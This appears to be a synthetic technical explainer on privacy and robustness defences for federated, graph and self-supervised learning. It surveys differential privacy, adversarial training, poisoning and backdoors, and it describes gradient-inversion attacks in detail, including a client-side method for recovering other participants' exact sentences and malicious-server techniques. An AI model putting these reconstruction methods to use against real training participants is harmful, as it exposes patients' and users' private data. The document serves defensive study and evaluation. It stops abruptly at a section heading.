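# Applying privacy and robustness defences to federated learning, graph learning and self-supervised learning

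## Three training settings and what ordinary defences assume

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. In the textbook case, one organisation holds all the data as a list of separate examples, such as photographs, each labelled by a person. The overall loss is the average of the losses on the individual examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, draws a random batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

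Most defences for machine learning were designed for this textbook case. Some protect privacy by limiting what a trained model reveals about its training records. Others protect robustness, which is the model's ability to keep working when somebody tampers with its inputs or training data. But much training no longer fits the textbook case. Phones and hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their records, fraud detectors learn from networks of transactions, and large models learn from unlabelled text and images. Because of how training runs in each of these settings, a defence that works in the textbook case may fail or need a new proof.

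### Training spread over many clients

In federated learning the data stay where they arose. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed the method at Google with phones in mind. Each phone, hospital or other party that trains on its own data is a client, and a central server coordinates them. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats the following round:

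1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client runs ordinary SGD on its own data for a few passes and arrives at its own weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends the result back. This message, whether it holds new weights, the change in the weights or a gradient, is the client's update.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more examples.

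If all $K$ clients take part, client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and there are $n$ examples in all, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

The local passes save communication, which is scarce when phones upload at 1 MB/s or less and join only while charging on an unmetered connection. The extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending one gradient per round. Averaging the weights of neural networks is generally risky. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the combined model performed badly. When the two models started from the same weights, as they do in every round of federated averaging, the combined model performed better than either original.

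Clients also differ from one another. One person's messages are not a random sample of everybody's, and some people type far more than others. This heterogeneity complicates defences, because an honest update from an unusual client can look like an attack.

The server never receives the raw records, but McMahan and colleagues pointed out that clients must still trust it to some degree. Their example is a model that works on word counts, where the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. This example shows that a 2025 survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, is too generous when it describes updates as free of personal information. The survey itself also lists data leakage through gradients among the threats. Attackers can reconstruct training data from updates (gradient inversion),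 and one defence is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

### Data that form a graph

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations or bank accounts joined by payments. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node, called its representation, from the features of the node and its neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls these networks the default for relational data, with uses that include recommendation, drug discovery and fraud detection.

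The standard example is the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is the table of input features. The matrix $\tilde A$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and a 1 on the diagonal so that each node counts as its own neighbour. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix with each node's number of neighbours, $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node $v$, the layer divides the vector of each neighbour $u$, including $v$ itself, by $\sqrt{d_v d_u}$, where $d$ is the number of neighbours. It then adds up the results, multiplies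 the sum by $W^{(l)}$ and applies $\sigma$. A neighbour with many links therefore contributes less. One layer mixes in information from nodes one edge away, and two layers reach nodes two edges away.

On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links, Kipf and Welling trained a two-layer model to sort papers into seven topics. They used labels for only 20 papers per topic but the features of every paper, including the test papers. Each training step used the whole graph. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports about 56% accuracy for an ordinary two-layer network and about 80% for a two-layer graph convolutional network, which also uses the links. The links account for that difference, so anyone who can alter them can affect the model's accuracy.

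### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a model on a task built from the raw data, so no person has to label the data. The result is often an encoder, a model that turns an input into a vector of numbers called an embedding. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a developer pretrains the encoder on unlabelled data, then either adjusts it with whatever labels are available or trains a small classifier on top of it. One encoder can thus be used for many later tasks that its makers never considered.

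Contrastive learning is a common form of this exercise. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, take a batch of $N$ images and make two altered copies ("views") of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder, followed by a small network that they discard after training, maps each of the $2N$ views to a vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

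$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The loss falls when matching views move together and when view $i$ moves away from the views of all the other images, the negatives. With a batch of 4,096 images there are 8,190 negatives for each pair.

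This is a version of the InfoNCE loss from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), which trains the encoder to identify a sample's true partner among several candidates. An encoder that gave every input the same vector would do no better than guessing. What the encoder learns depends on how the inputs are altered. Cropping alone gave poor results, and Chen and colleagues suspected that the network was matching crops by colour, since crops of one picture tend to have similar colours. After they added colour distortion and trained for longer, a linear classifier on the embeddings reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, which matched a standard network trained with labels.

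Embeddings can hold more information than a later task needs, which can put privacy at risk. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder on recordings of 251 speakers without speaker labels, and a linear classifier could then identify the speaker from the embeddings with 97.4% accuracy.

Language models avoid human labels more simply, by predicting the next word, which the text itself supplies. McMahan and colleagues observed the same about phone keyboards, where "entered text is self-labeled".

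### The attacks and who can carry them out

The main terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, are used throughout the field. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes an input to a trained model so that the model makes a mistake. The change is often too small for a person to notice, but real attackers can use cruder methods. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about. Attackers had made most of them by simply cropping, masking or blurring images.

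Poisoning happens during training. The attacker corrupts the training data, or in federated learning the updates, to damage the model in general or to change its answer on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a special case in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. In one case outside the laboratory, somebody submitted many near-identical samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal service came to misclassify that family.

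In a privacy attack, the attacker uses a model to learn about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. One method that takes little compute is to check the model's loss on that record. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so a record with an unusually low loss was probably one of them. If the training set consists of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the content of the training records.

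Who can attack, and how, depends on the setting. In federated learning, the server and any client are possible attackers. The server reads the updates and can try to reconstruct data from them. A client can send any update, which allows poisoning and backdoors. When the server selects a client, that client also receives the shared model and can test whether a record was in the training data.

In a graph, the attacker is often an ordinary participant who opens accounts, adds links or edits a profile. These changes can shift the model's prediction about someone else without altering that person's record. Evasion and poisoning are also harder to distinguish, because the training graph may already contain the nodes that the model will later classify.

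For self-supervised models, the most obvious attacker is someone who contributes data. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) describes adversaries who insert images, or images with matching captions, into the large datasets used to train encoders. In every setting, users of the finished model can also attempt evasion and membership inference without taking part in training.

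### Three ordinary defences

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two adjacent datasets $d$ and $d'$ and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S] + \delta .$$

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call two datasets adjacent if one contains a single labelled image that the other lacks. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding that image can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, plus a small allowance $\delta$. This bound directly limits how successful membership inference can be.

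The strength of such a guarantee depends on the size of $\varepsilon$ and on the privacy unit. The 2020 US Census release used an $\varepsilon$ of 19.61, which allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 300 million. A bound that loose guarantees very little, though actual attacks may achieve far less than it allows. The privacy unit is the one example, user, edge or node by which adjacent datasets differ. A guarantee for one example gives much weaker protection to a person who contributed a thousand. Differences like these make vendors' claims hard to compare, and NIST has issued guidelines for evaluating them.

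The usual way to train with this guarantee is differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD. For each example $i$ in a batch $B$, the algorithm computes the gradient $g_i$, shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit $C$, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum:

$$\bar g_i = g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}\right),\qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i\in B}\bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

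The optimiser then moves the weights a step against $\tilde g$. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, stresses that clipping comes before averaging and acts on each example separately. This limits the sensitivity, the most that adding or removing one privacy unit can change a computed quantity. After clipping, one example can change the sum by at most $C$, and the noise is proportional to $C$. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still uses the recipe in this form.

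Each training step leaks a little information about the data, so an accounting method has to add up the total privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues gave an example in which each step samples 1% of the data, $\sigma$ is 4, $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$ and training lasts 10,000 steps. Their accounting method gave an $\varepsilon$ of 1.26, compared with about 9.34 from the best earlier theorem for the same training and noise. DP-SGD is slow because it computes a separate gradient for every example. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the noise often lowers accuracy significantly and that the method can amplify existing biases.

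Adversarial training is the main empirical defence against evasion. It replaces each training input with the worst altered version that the defender can find:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{r_i\in\mathcal S} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+r_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal S$ is the set of permitted changes $r_i$, for example those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount. An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum by repeatedly moving the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulling the result back into the permitted set. A one-step attack takes less computation, but *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) recounts that PGD later defeated models trained against it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial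 Attacks* (2017) argues that a model which withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. This conjecture is well supported but unproved. Training against PGD takes much more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Defenders counter poisoning by filtering the data or by using statistics that a few bad values cannot change much. One early filter adds each example to the training set and discards it if accuracy falls. Other filters look for outliers, or for examples that are far from the rest of their class. Robust statistics leave the bad values in but limit their influence. For example, the mean of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 is 20.8, while the median is 1.0.

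### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against others. A model's accuracy under one attack is an upper limit on its accuracy under the strongest attack, and the gap can be very large. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Tramèr and co-workers later circumvented 13 published defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

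Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by rounding the input. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so they fail and the defence looks strong, but all the model's weaknesses remain. An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when running the model forwards but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and the attack works again. Attackers have beaten rules for screening clients' updates in federated learning in a similar way, by optimising their malicious updates with passing the screen as a constraint.

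Proven guarantees are a better defence than secrecy, since attackers can often learn or guess what a defender does. The theorem behind DP-SGD holds even against an adversary who knows the algorithm, has the final weights and controls all the other training records. For evasion, a certificate proves that no attack of a stated size can change a prediction. Randomized smoothing produces such certificates by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. But a proof covers only the situation it describes, and software can depart from it, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend also auditing private training with real attacks.

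### What changes outside the textbook case

All of these defences rely on three features of the textbook case. First, one party sees all the data, so it can compute any gradient, compare any two records and add noise at the right moment. Second, each record influences training separately through its own term in the loss, so clipping one record's gradient limits that record's influence. Third, labels define what counts as an error. Adversarial training uses $y_i$ to find changes to the input that increase the loss, and many filters look for examples that do not fit their label.

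In federated learning, no party sees all the data, because the server cannot inspect records and each client sees only its own. If the clients distrust the server, someone else has to add the noise that differential privacy requires. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list both differential privacy and robust aggregation, which combines updates by median-like rules, among the defences that heterogeneity undermines.

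In a two-layer graph convolutional network, a node's features affect the loss of every labelled node within two edges, so clipping the gradient of one loss term no longer limits that node's total influence on training. Contrastive learning has the same problem because every image in a batch appears in the denominator of every other image's loss. Next-word prediction mostly avoids this because the loss on one document does not involve the others.

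Self-supervised learning uses no labels, so there is no $y_i$ to put into the adversarial training formula, and a poisoned image has no wrong label to reveal it. These settings can also be combined. Kuniyilh and Machacy review attacks on contrastive encoders that many clients train together, where the server has neither records nor labels to check.

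## The Swedish hospital pilot and the reconstruction of data from updates

In autumn 2022, two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to use federated learning to train a model together. The model was meant to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days of their last stay.

The plan became the first "regulatory sandbox" of the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY), a series of meetings in which the regulator advises one project on how data protection law applies to it. According to IMY's *English Summary* of March 2023, the providers appeared to have a legal basis for training locally on their own patients' data. But IMY judged that combining the two local models would count as disclosing personal data, because either provider could obtain personal data about the other's patients through deliberate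 attacks, which would be "possible, albeit cumbersome". Swedish law generally treats patient data as secret, and IMY did not assess whether any exception applied. It warned that its conclusion might not hold for other forms of federated learning.

IMY named two attacks, membership inference and model inversion. In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to work out what its training data looked like. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) instead describe the risk as gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training data from updates, and report that the project ended without an extension because of this risk. IMY's summary mentions neither gradient inversion nor the project's end. One of Valadi's co-authors works at AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, which supported the pilot.

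Membership inference and model inversion can work on the finished model that both hospitals keep, while gradient inversion needs an update, so evidence that gradient inversion fails would not refute IMY's conclusion. It would still matter for the many federated projects in which a server collects updates. Valadi and colleagues wrote their study partly because such projects depend on risk assessments like IMY's. They add that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that somebody assesses the specific risks.

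### Reconstruction as an optimisation problem

A client's gradient depends on its data, and in the simplest case it reveals them completely. Take a layer that computes $z = Wx + b$ from a record $x$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z}\,x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z}.$$

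Each row of the gradient for $W$ is the record $x$ multiplied by one number, and the gradient for $b$ contains that number. An attacker who sees both gradients can recover $x$ by dividing a row by its number, as long as the number is not zero. Many models for tables of patient data begin with a layer like this. When a client trains on several records at once, the gradient for $W$ is an average of such products, so the division returns a mixture of records.

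For images and deeper networks, attackers usually search for the data instead. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this attack in 2019, and Valadi and colleagues write it as

$$\arg\min_{x,y}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_\theta(x,y),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal L_\theta(x^*,y^*)\big).$$

Here $(x^*,y^*)$ is the client's real input and label, $\theta$ is the set of weights that the server sent out, and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients. The attacker knows $\theta$ and has the client's gradient, which is the second term. The attacker starts from a guess $x$, often pure noise, computes the gradient that this guess would have produced, measures its distance from the client's gradient, and changes the pixels of the guess to reduce that distance. Unlike ordinary training, this process changes the data and keeps the weights fixed. After thousands of repetitions, the guess may look like the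 client's picture.

Later attacks build on this formula. Geiping and co-workers compared only the directions of the two gradients and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, since natural images are mostly smooth. Other attacks assumed that the attacker had extra knowledge. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some attacks depended on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them.

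One such assumption concerns batch normalisation, a common component of image models that rescales values inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found that existing attacks were impractical when clients updated these statistics during training. They then built an attack that worked in this situation on medical images. Valadi and colleagues object that it relies heavily on the predictable structure of medical images and would not easily transfer to ordinary photographs, but this does not reduce the risk to a hospital training on medical images.

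### Photographs and a curious server

In a paper revised in October 2026, Valadi and colleagues tested how well the search works against current image models. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates it receives. In most tests, they made the attack easy by having the client train on one image for one step and giving the attacker the correct label.

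They also strengthened the attack. Clients that use batch normalisation often send back running averages of their statistics. By default each new average is 90% the old value, which the server itself sent out, and 10% the value for the client's batch. The server can therefore recover the batch mean exactly:

$$\mu^{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu^{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu^{\text{old}}.$$

It then looks for an image that produces the same statistics as well as the same gradient.

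The main test used models trained on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. These models do not use batch normalisation statistics in the same way, so the attacker estimated comparable statistics from other images. The score below is SSIM, which measures structural similarity and is 1 for identical images.

| Model | SSIM | Visible content in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Coarse structure and part of the colouring |
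| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Weak traces of overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Weak traces of overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

When the client trained on two images instead of one, the quality of the reconstruction from Swin-T also fell sharply, to an SSIM of 0.108. Valadi and colleagues conclude that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned vision models with this type of attack.

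The scores alone are a poor guide. In another test, on batches of 16 small images, reconstructions with an SSIM of 0.054 kept recognisable content, while reconstructions from ConvNeXt-T scored 0.343 for little more than matching colours. The researchers therefore also judged the pictures by eye.

Small design choices greatly affected whether the attack worked. In that test on small images, it worked on a version of the ResNet18 network that normalises values before each convolution and failed on a version that normalises them afterwards. Three object detectors resisted the attack when the client trained them in the usual way. For one of them, YOLOv8-nano, the usual way is to normalise with the client's own data. When the client used fixed statistics instead, YOLOv8-nano leaked a faint but visible image.

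An attack might fail only because its search went in the wrong direction. To check, Valadi and colleagues moved step by step from random noise to the real image, comparing how much each step reduced the gradient mismatch with the reductions from ten random steps of the same length. For the detectors in training mode, the best random step reduced the mismatch more than the step towards the real image in about 88 to 97% of comparisons, so a search starting from noise would have nothing to guide it towards the image. However, this check could not distinguish weak models from strong ones at 224 by 224 pixels, so the ImageNet result depends on the failure of the attacks.

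That result has other limits. Each setting used one target image, and the researchers chose the ImageNet target because it was easy to reconstruct from Swin-T, which may have made the other models look safer than they are. They also excluded attacks that use knowledge learned from similar images. One such attack, GradViT, had already reconstructed 224-by-224 images from the gradients of vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16. Valadi and colleagues say their conclusions do not cover common medical-imaging models, which are often small networks for low-resolution images and resemble the configurations that leaked. They also did not test tabular models like the one in the Swedish pilot.

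### Sentences and a curious client

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much more worrying result with text. The attacker is another client that receives only the shared model before and after a round, as every participant does, and never sees an individual update.

From the change in the weights and the learning rate, the attacker calculates the average gradient $G$ of all $c$ clients. It knows its own gradient $G^{(\text{adv})}$, so it can remove it:

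$$R_0=\frac{c\,G-G^{(\text{adv})}}{c-1}.$$

The remainder, $R_0$, is the average gradient of the other clients. With two clients, it is exactly the other client's gradient. In a two-hospital project with plain averaging, each hospital would therefore know the other's update, just as a server that sees individual updates would.

With more clients, the attacker has to separate many sentences that the averaging has mixed together. The attack proceeds in a loop:

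1. It lists the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the clients used. In many language models, a token's row in the input table receives a gradient only if the token occurred in the training text. In one test this gave 866 of the 921 tokens and no false ones.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens. At each step it prefers continuations that fit the gradient of the output layer and that the language model considers fluent.
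3. It checks each candidate. If a sentence was in the training data, its gradient must be present in $R_0$ at one consistent strength $\beta$. The attacker computes the candidate's gradient from the shared weights, estimates the strength separately for each distinct token, and accepts the sentence only if at least three tokens fit and agree, including one near the end.
4. It subtracts the gradients of all accepted sentences and starts again with the remainder:

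$$R = R_0 - \sum_{x\ \text{accepted}} \beta_x\,\nabla \mathcal L(x;\theta).$$

The subtraction works because an average of gradients is a sum of separate contributions, and anyone with the weights can compute the contribution of a known sentence. Removing the sentences that stand out uncovers weaker ones. In a test with four other clients, each holding 32 short film-review sentences, the first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences. Seven more passes recovered another 49.

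Earlier methods struggled with this much text. DAGER, the strongest of them, checks whether a token's vector lies within the space that the gradient spans. That space grows with the number of tokens in the batch. Once there are as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions (768 for the smallest model here), the space can include every vector, and the check then rules nothing out. With up to four times that many tokens, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly. They report a precision of 100%, meaning that every sentence the attack accepted was real. From 128 sentences of Enron company email, the attack recovered names, phone numbers and a note about a doctor's appointment, word for word.

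DAGER and two other earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly in these tests. Counting only exact matches somewhat understates DAGER's performance, because it misses the last token of a sentence by design, so even an otherwise perfect recovery doesn't count. The new attack also scored higher on partial matches in almost every setting.

The attack's precision was not always perfect. It fell to 80% when the researchers raised the maximum length of the email sentences to 64 tokens, and to 66.7% at 96 tokens. The attack also depends on the type of model and on how the clients train. It requires clients to fine-tune all the weights, whereas many projects save communication by training only a small set of added ones. It also requires the server to apply a plain average of the gradients. The attack recovered nothing when the server used the FedAdam optimiser, which in the first round keeps little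 more than the sign of each gradient entry, although an attacker who allowed for the optimiser might do better.

The full method also needs a "parallel-residual" language model, such as Pythia or GPT-J. In these models, the first feed-forward layer processes each token without its context, so the attacker can calculate that layer's values for every token in advance and use them to separate the tokens' gradients. In most other language models, the layer receives information that attention has already mixed across tokens. A reduced version of the attack can still recover some sentences from these models, but so far with much weaker results. On GPT-2, it accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, and 38 of them were correct. On Mistral-7B, a larger model of the same general type, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences.

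### Why the results differ

Researchers long regarded text as a harder target than images, because an attacker can adjust pixels smoothly but not words. Shrikanth and colleagues tested whole sentences instead of adjusting words. A sentence's tokens come from a finite list, and a candidate sentence either accounts for its part of the gradient or does not. An attacker has no comparable test for images, because an image can be slightly wrong in every pixel.

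Two papers at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 reviewed the field before that result, both under the title *SoK*, for "systematisation of knowledge". Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) classify the attacks by what the attacker knows and can do, and count gradient inversion among the most critical threats to federated learning. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) call the attacks constrained, fragile and easy to defend against. They concentrated on images and an honest-but-curious server, and thought the threat to language models was limited. The November 2026 result weakens their judgement about language models.

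Du and colleagues' findings explain much of the variation among image attacks. Most demonstrations assume that the client takes one training step, so its update is a single gradient. With several steps, the update combines gradients from a model that keeps changing. On batches of four small images, the reconstruction error rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.252 after eight. Du and colleagues consider anything above 0.1 unrecognisable. The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but were less effective beyond those limits. They also worked mainly in the early rounds of training. Even good reconstructions could lose the private part of an image. For example, the attack recovered the outline of a clock but not the time.

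In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, from the same conference, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) disputed the reassuring view. They surveyed published federated learning projects to find realistic settings, then attacked images in batches of 16 to 64, with a server that followed the protocol. Their method, FedLeak, matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values and dampens steps that would overshoot. They measured quality by PSNR, treating scores below 10 as meaningless and scores above 20 as a sign that nearly all images are recognisable. FedLeak reached 23.35 for photographs of skin lesions in batches of 16.

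Tissue slides from lung and colon cancer were harder to reconstruct. FedLeak scored 18.40 when each client took one step and 13.55 when it took twelve, or one pass over the client's 200 images. In the twelve-step case, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of the reconstructions clearly showed the same thing as the original, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack. More local steps therefore protect clients, but leaking one patient image in five is still serious. Fan and colleagues also saw little change in the attack's success after the first few rounds, contrary to Du's finding.

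Fan's and Valadi's groups also disagree about why attacks fail. Fan's group argues that the attacker's search doesn't find the real image, even though the gradient contains enough information to identify it. A small ResNet10 has about 4.9 million weights, each of which gives the attacker an equation, while a small image of a digit has only 784 unknown pixels, so the real image should be the only solution. Valadi's group argues that in large models many different images produce nearly the same gradient. For some models, their search succeeded only when it started close to the real image, which supports this explanation but does not prove it.

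A proof by Du and colleagues settles part of the dispute. If a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights, at least one other batch gives exactly the same gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a batch of 64 contains about 9.6 million, roughly twice the number of weights in ResNet10. An attacker therefore cannot be sure of recovering such a batch exactly, but may still recover a recognisable approximation. The proof does not explain why Valadi's attack failed on single images, because there the weights far outnumber the pixels. Valadi and colleagues did not test FedLeak on their models, so a better search might still succeed.

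A malicious server is much more dangerous than a curious one because it can change the model before sending it out. Du and colleagues describe one attack in which the server inserts a very large layer at the front of the network, with weights chosen so that different images affect different parts of the gradient. In another, the server sets most of the weights in the final layer to zero, so that the gradient of a batch reflects only one target example. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of these attackers, reports that such attacks can work on batches of any size, while curious servers struggle with large ones. The usual reply is that clients could notice the tampering, but they would have to inspect the models they receive.

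A malicious server may also threaten tabular data like those in the Swedish pilot. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that lets the attacker verify that a reconstructed record is correct. This challenges the belief that tables are safer than pictures, which is held partly because an attacker can see whether a reconstructed photograph makes sense, whereas a row of plausible laboratory values might be wrong.

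### What averaging, hidden updates and noise would stop

Averaging protects clients only from attackers who see just the average. In ordinary federated learning, the server receives every update before averaging them, so averaging does not hinder a curious server. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. Fan and colleagues found that FedLeak became much weaker when it had only the sum of two clients' updates, and failed with the sum of three, which covered 576 images. A malicious server may get around this protection by sending out altered weights that remove every contribution except the targeted client's from the sum.

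Secure aggregation would not stop the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, because the attacking client already works from the combined update. Only averaging over more data helps. Recovery fell to about 40% when the average covered 512 short sentences and approached zero in the largest tests. A phone company that combines updates from thousands of users in each round therefore has some protection from curious participants, but two hospitals have none, because each can subtract its own update from the total and recover the other's.

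Clipping, the other half of DP-SGD, does little by itself to prevent reconstruction. In Shrikanth's tests, the attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. Du and colleagues found that clipping had almost no effect on image attacks, even when it badly reduced accuracy. Shrinking a whole update doesn't change its direction, which is often all that image attacks compare. The text attack estimates how strongly each sentence contributes to the update anyway.

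Every amount of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced the text attack's exact recovery to zero. However, their attack accepts only very close matches, so an attacker who knew about the noise could loosen the checks and might recover some sentences, along with more false ones. For images, Fan and colleagues combined DP-SGD with a defence that prunes the update. FedLeak still extracted some content when $\varepsilon$ was 1,000 or more, but nothing when it was 100 or less. An $\varepsilon$ of 100 is practically worthless as a formal guarantee, so noise can defeat this attack at levels far too low to provide meaningful proven privacy.

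Studies disagree on how much these defences reduce accuracy. Du and colleagues stopped image reconstruction attacks by rounding each entry of the update to two bits, and lost no more than 5% accuracy. Fan and colleagues tested defences against the FedLeak attack on tissue slides. They found that rounding worked only when it had ruined the model, and that the other defences they tried lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 50% before the reconstructed images became meaningless.

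Rounding and secure aggregation also leave the finished model open to the membership inference that IMY named. Differential privacy can provably limit both kinds of attack if $\varepsilon$ is small and the privacy unit is the whole patient or user.

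## Google's keyboard and differential privacy for phone users

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, suggests the next word while a person types. Google uses federated learning to train the small language models behind these suggestions on text that people have typed on their phones. That text can include addresses, card numbers and private messages, and a model can memorise some of it even if the text never leaves the phone. Google therefore wanted to train the models with differential privacy. DP-SGD was the obvious starting point, but it usually protects single examples and relies on random sampling, neither of which suits a keyboard.

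### From examples to users

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) says Google chose user-level differential privacy because one user can repeat the same sensitive information in many examples. If someone texts the same door code to twenty visitors, the code appears in twenty examples, and a guarantee for single examples protects it only weakly. User-level differential privacy requires the trained model to stay statistically almost the same if all of one user's examples are left out.

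Federated learning makes the user a convenient privacy unit because a phone condenses all its data into one update per round, as McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, point out. Google's first algorithm of this kind, DP-FedAvg, moved the clipping step of DP-SGD from the example to the phone. If $m$ phones take part in a round and phone $k$ sends the update $\Delta_k$, the server computes

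$$\tilde\Delta=\frac1m\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Delta_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

A person can now shift the sum by at most $C$, whether they have typed ten sentences or ten thousand. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. Strictly speaking, each device counts as a separate user, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two.

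### Why the sampling argument fails

DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from random sampling. If every batch is a uniformly random sample, an observer doesn't know whether a given person was in it, which protects that person in addition to the noise. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) states that with a random batch of $k$ records out of $n$, a step needs only about $k/n$ of the noise for the same guarantee. For 6,500 phones out of the roughly 4.2 million in Gboard's Spanish population, that would be about 650 times less noise.

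Google's server cannot draw such a sample, because phones join only when they are idle and charging, and the available phones change from hour to hour. McMahan and Thakurta give the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The server must either take all of them, so the selection is not random, or stop and wait. Researchers had proposed that phones pick their own check-in times at random, but this requires a large supply of available phones and would have meant complex changes to Google's production system. Google still deployed DP-FedAvg in 2020 and tested the model for memorisation, but it could not offer a meaningful formal guarantee.

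### Noise on running totals

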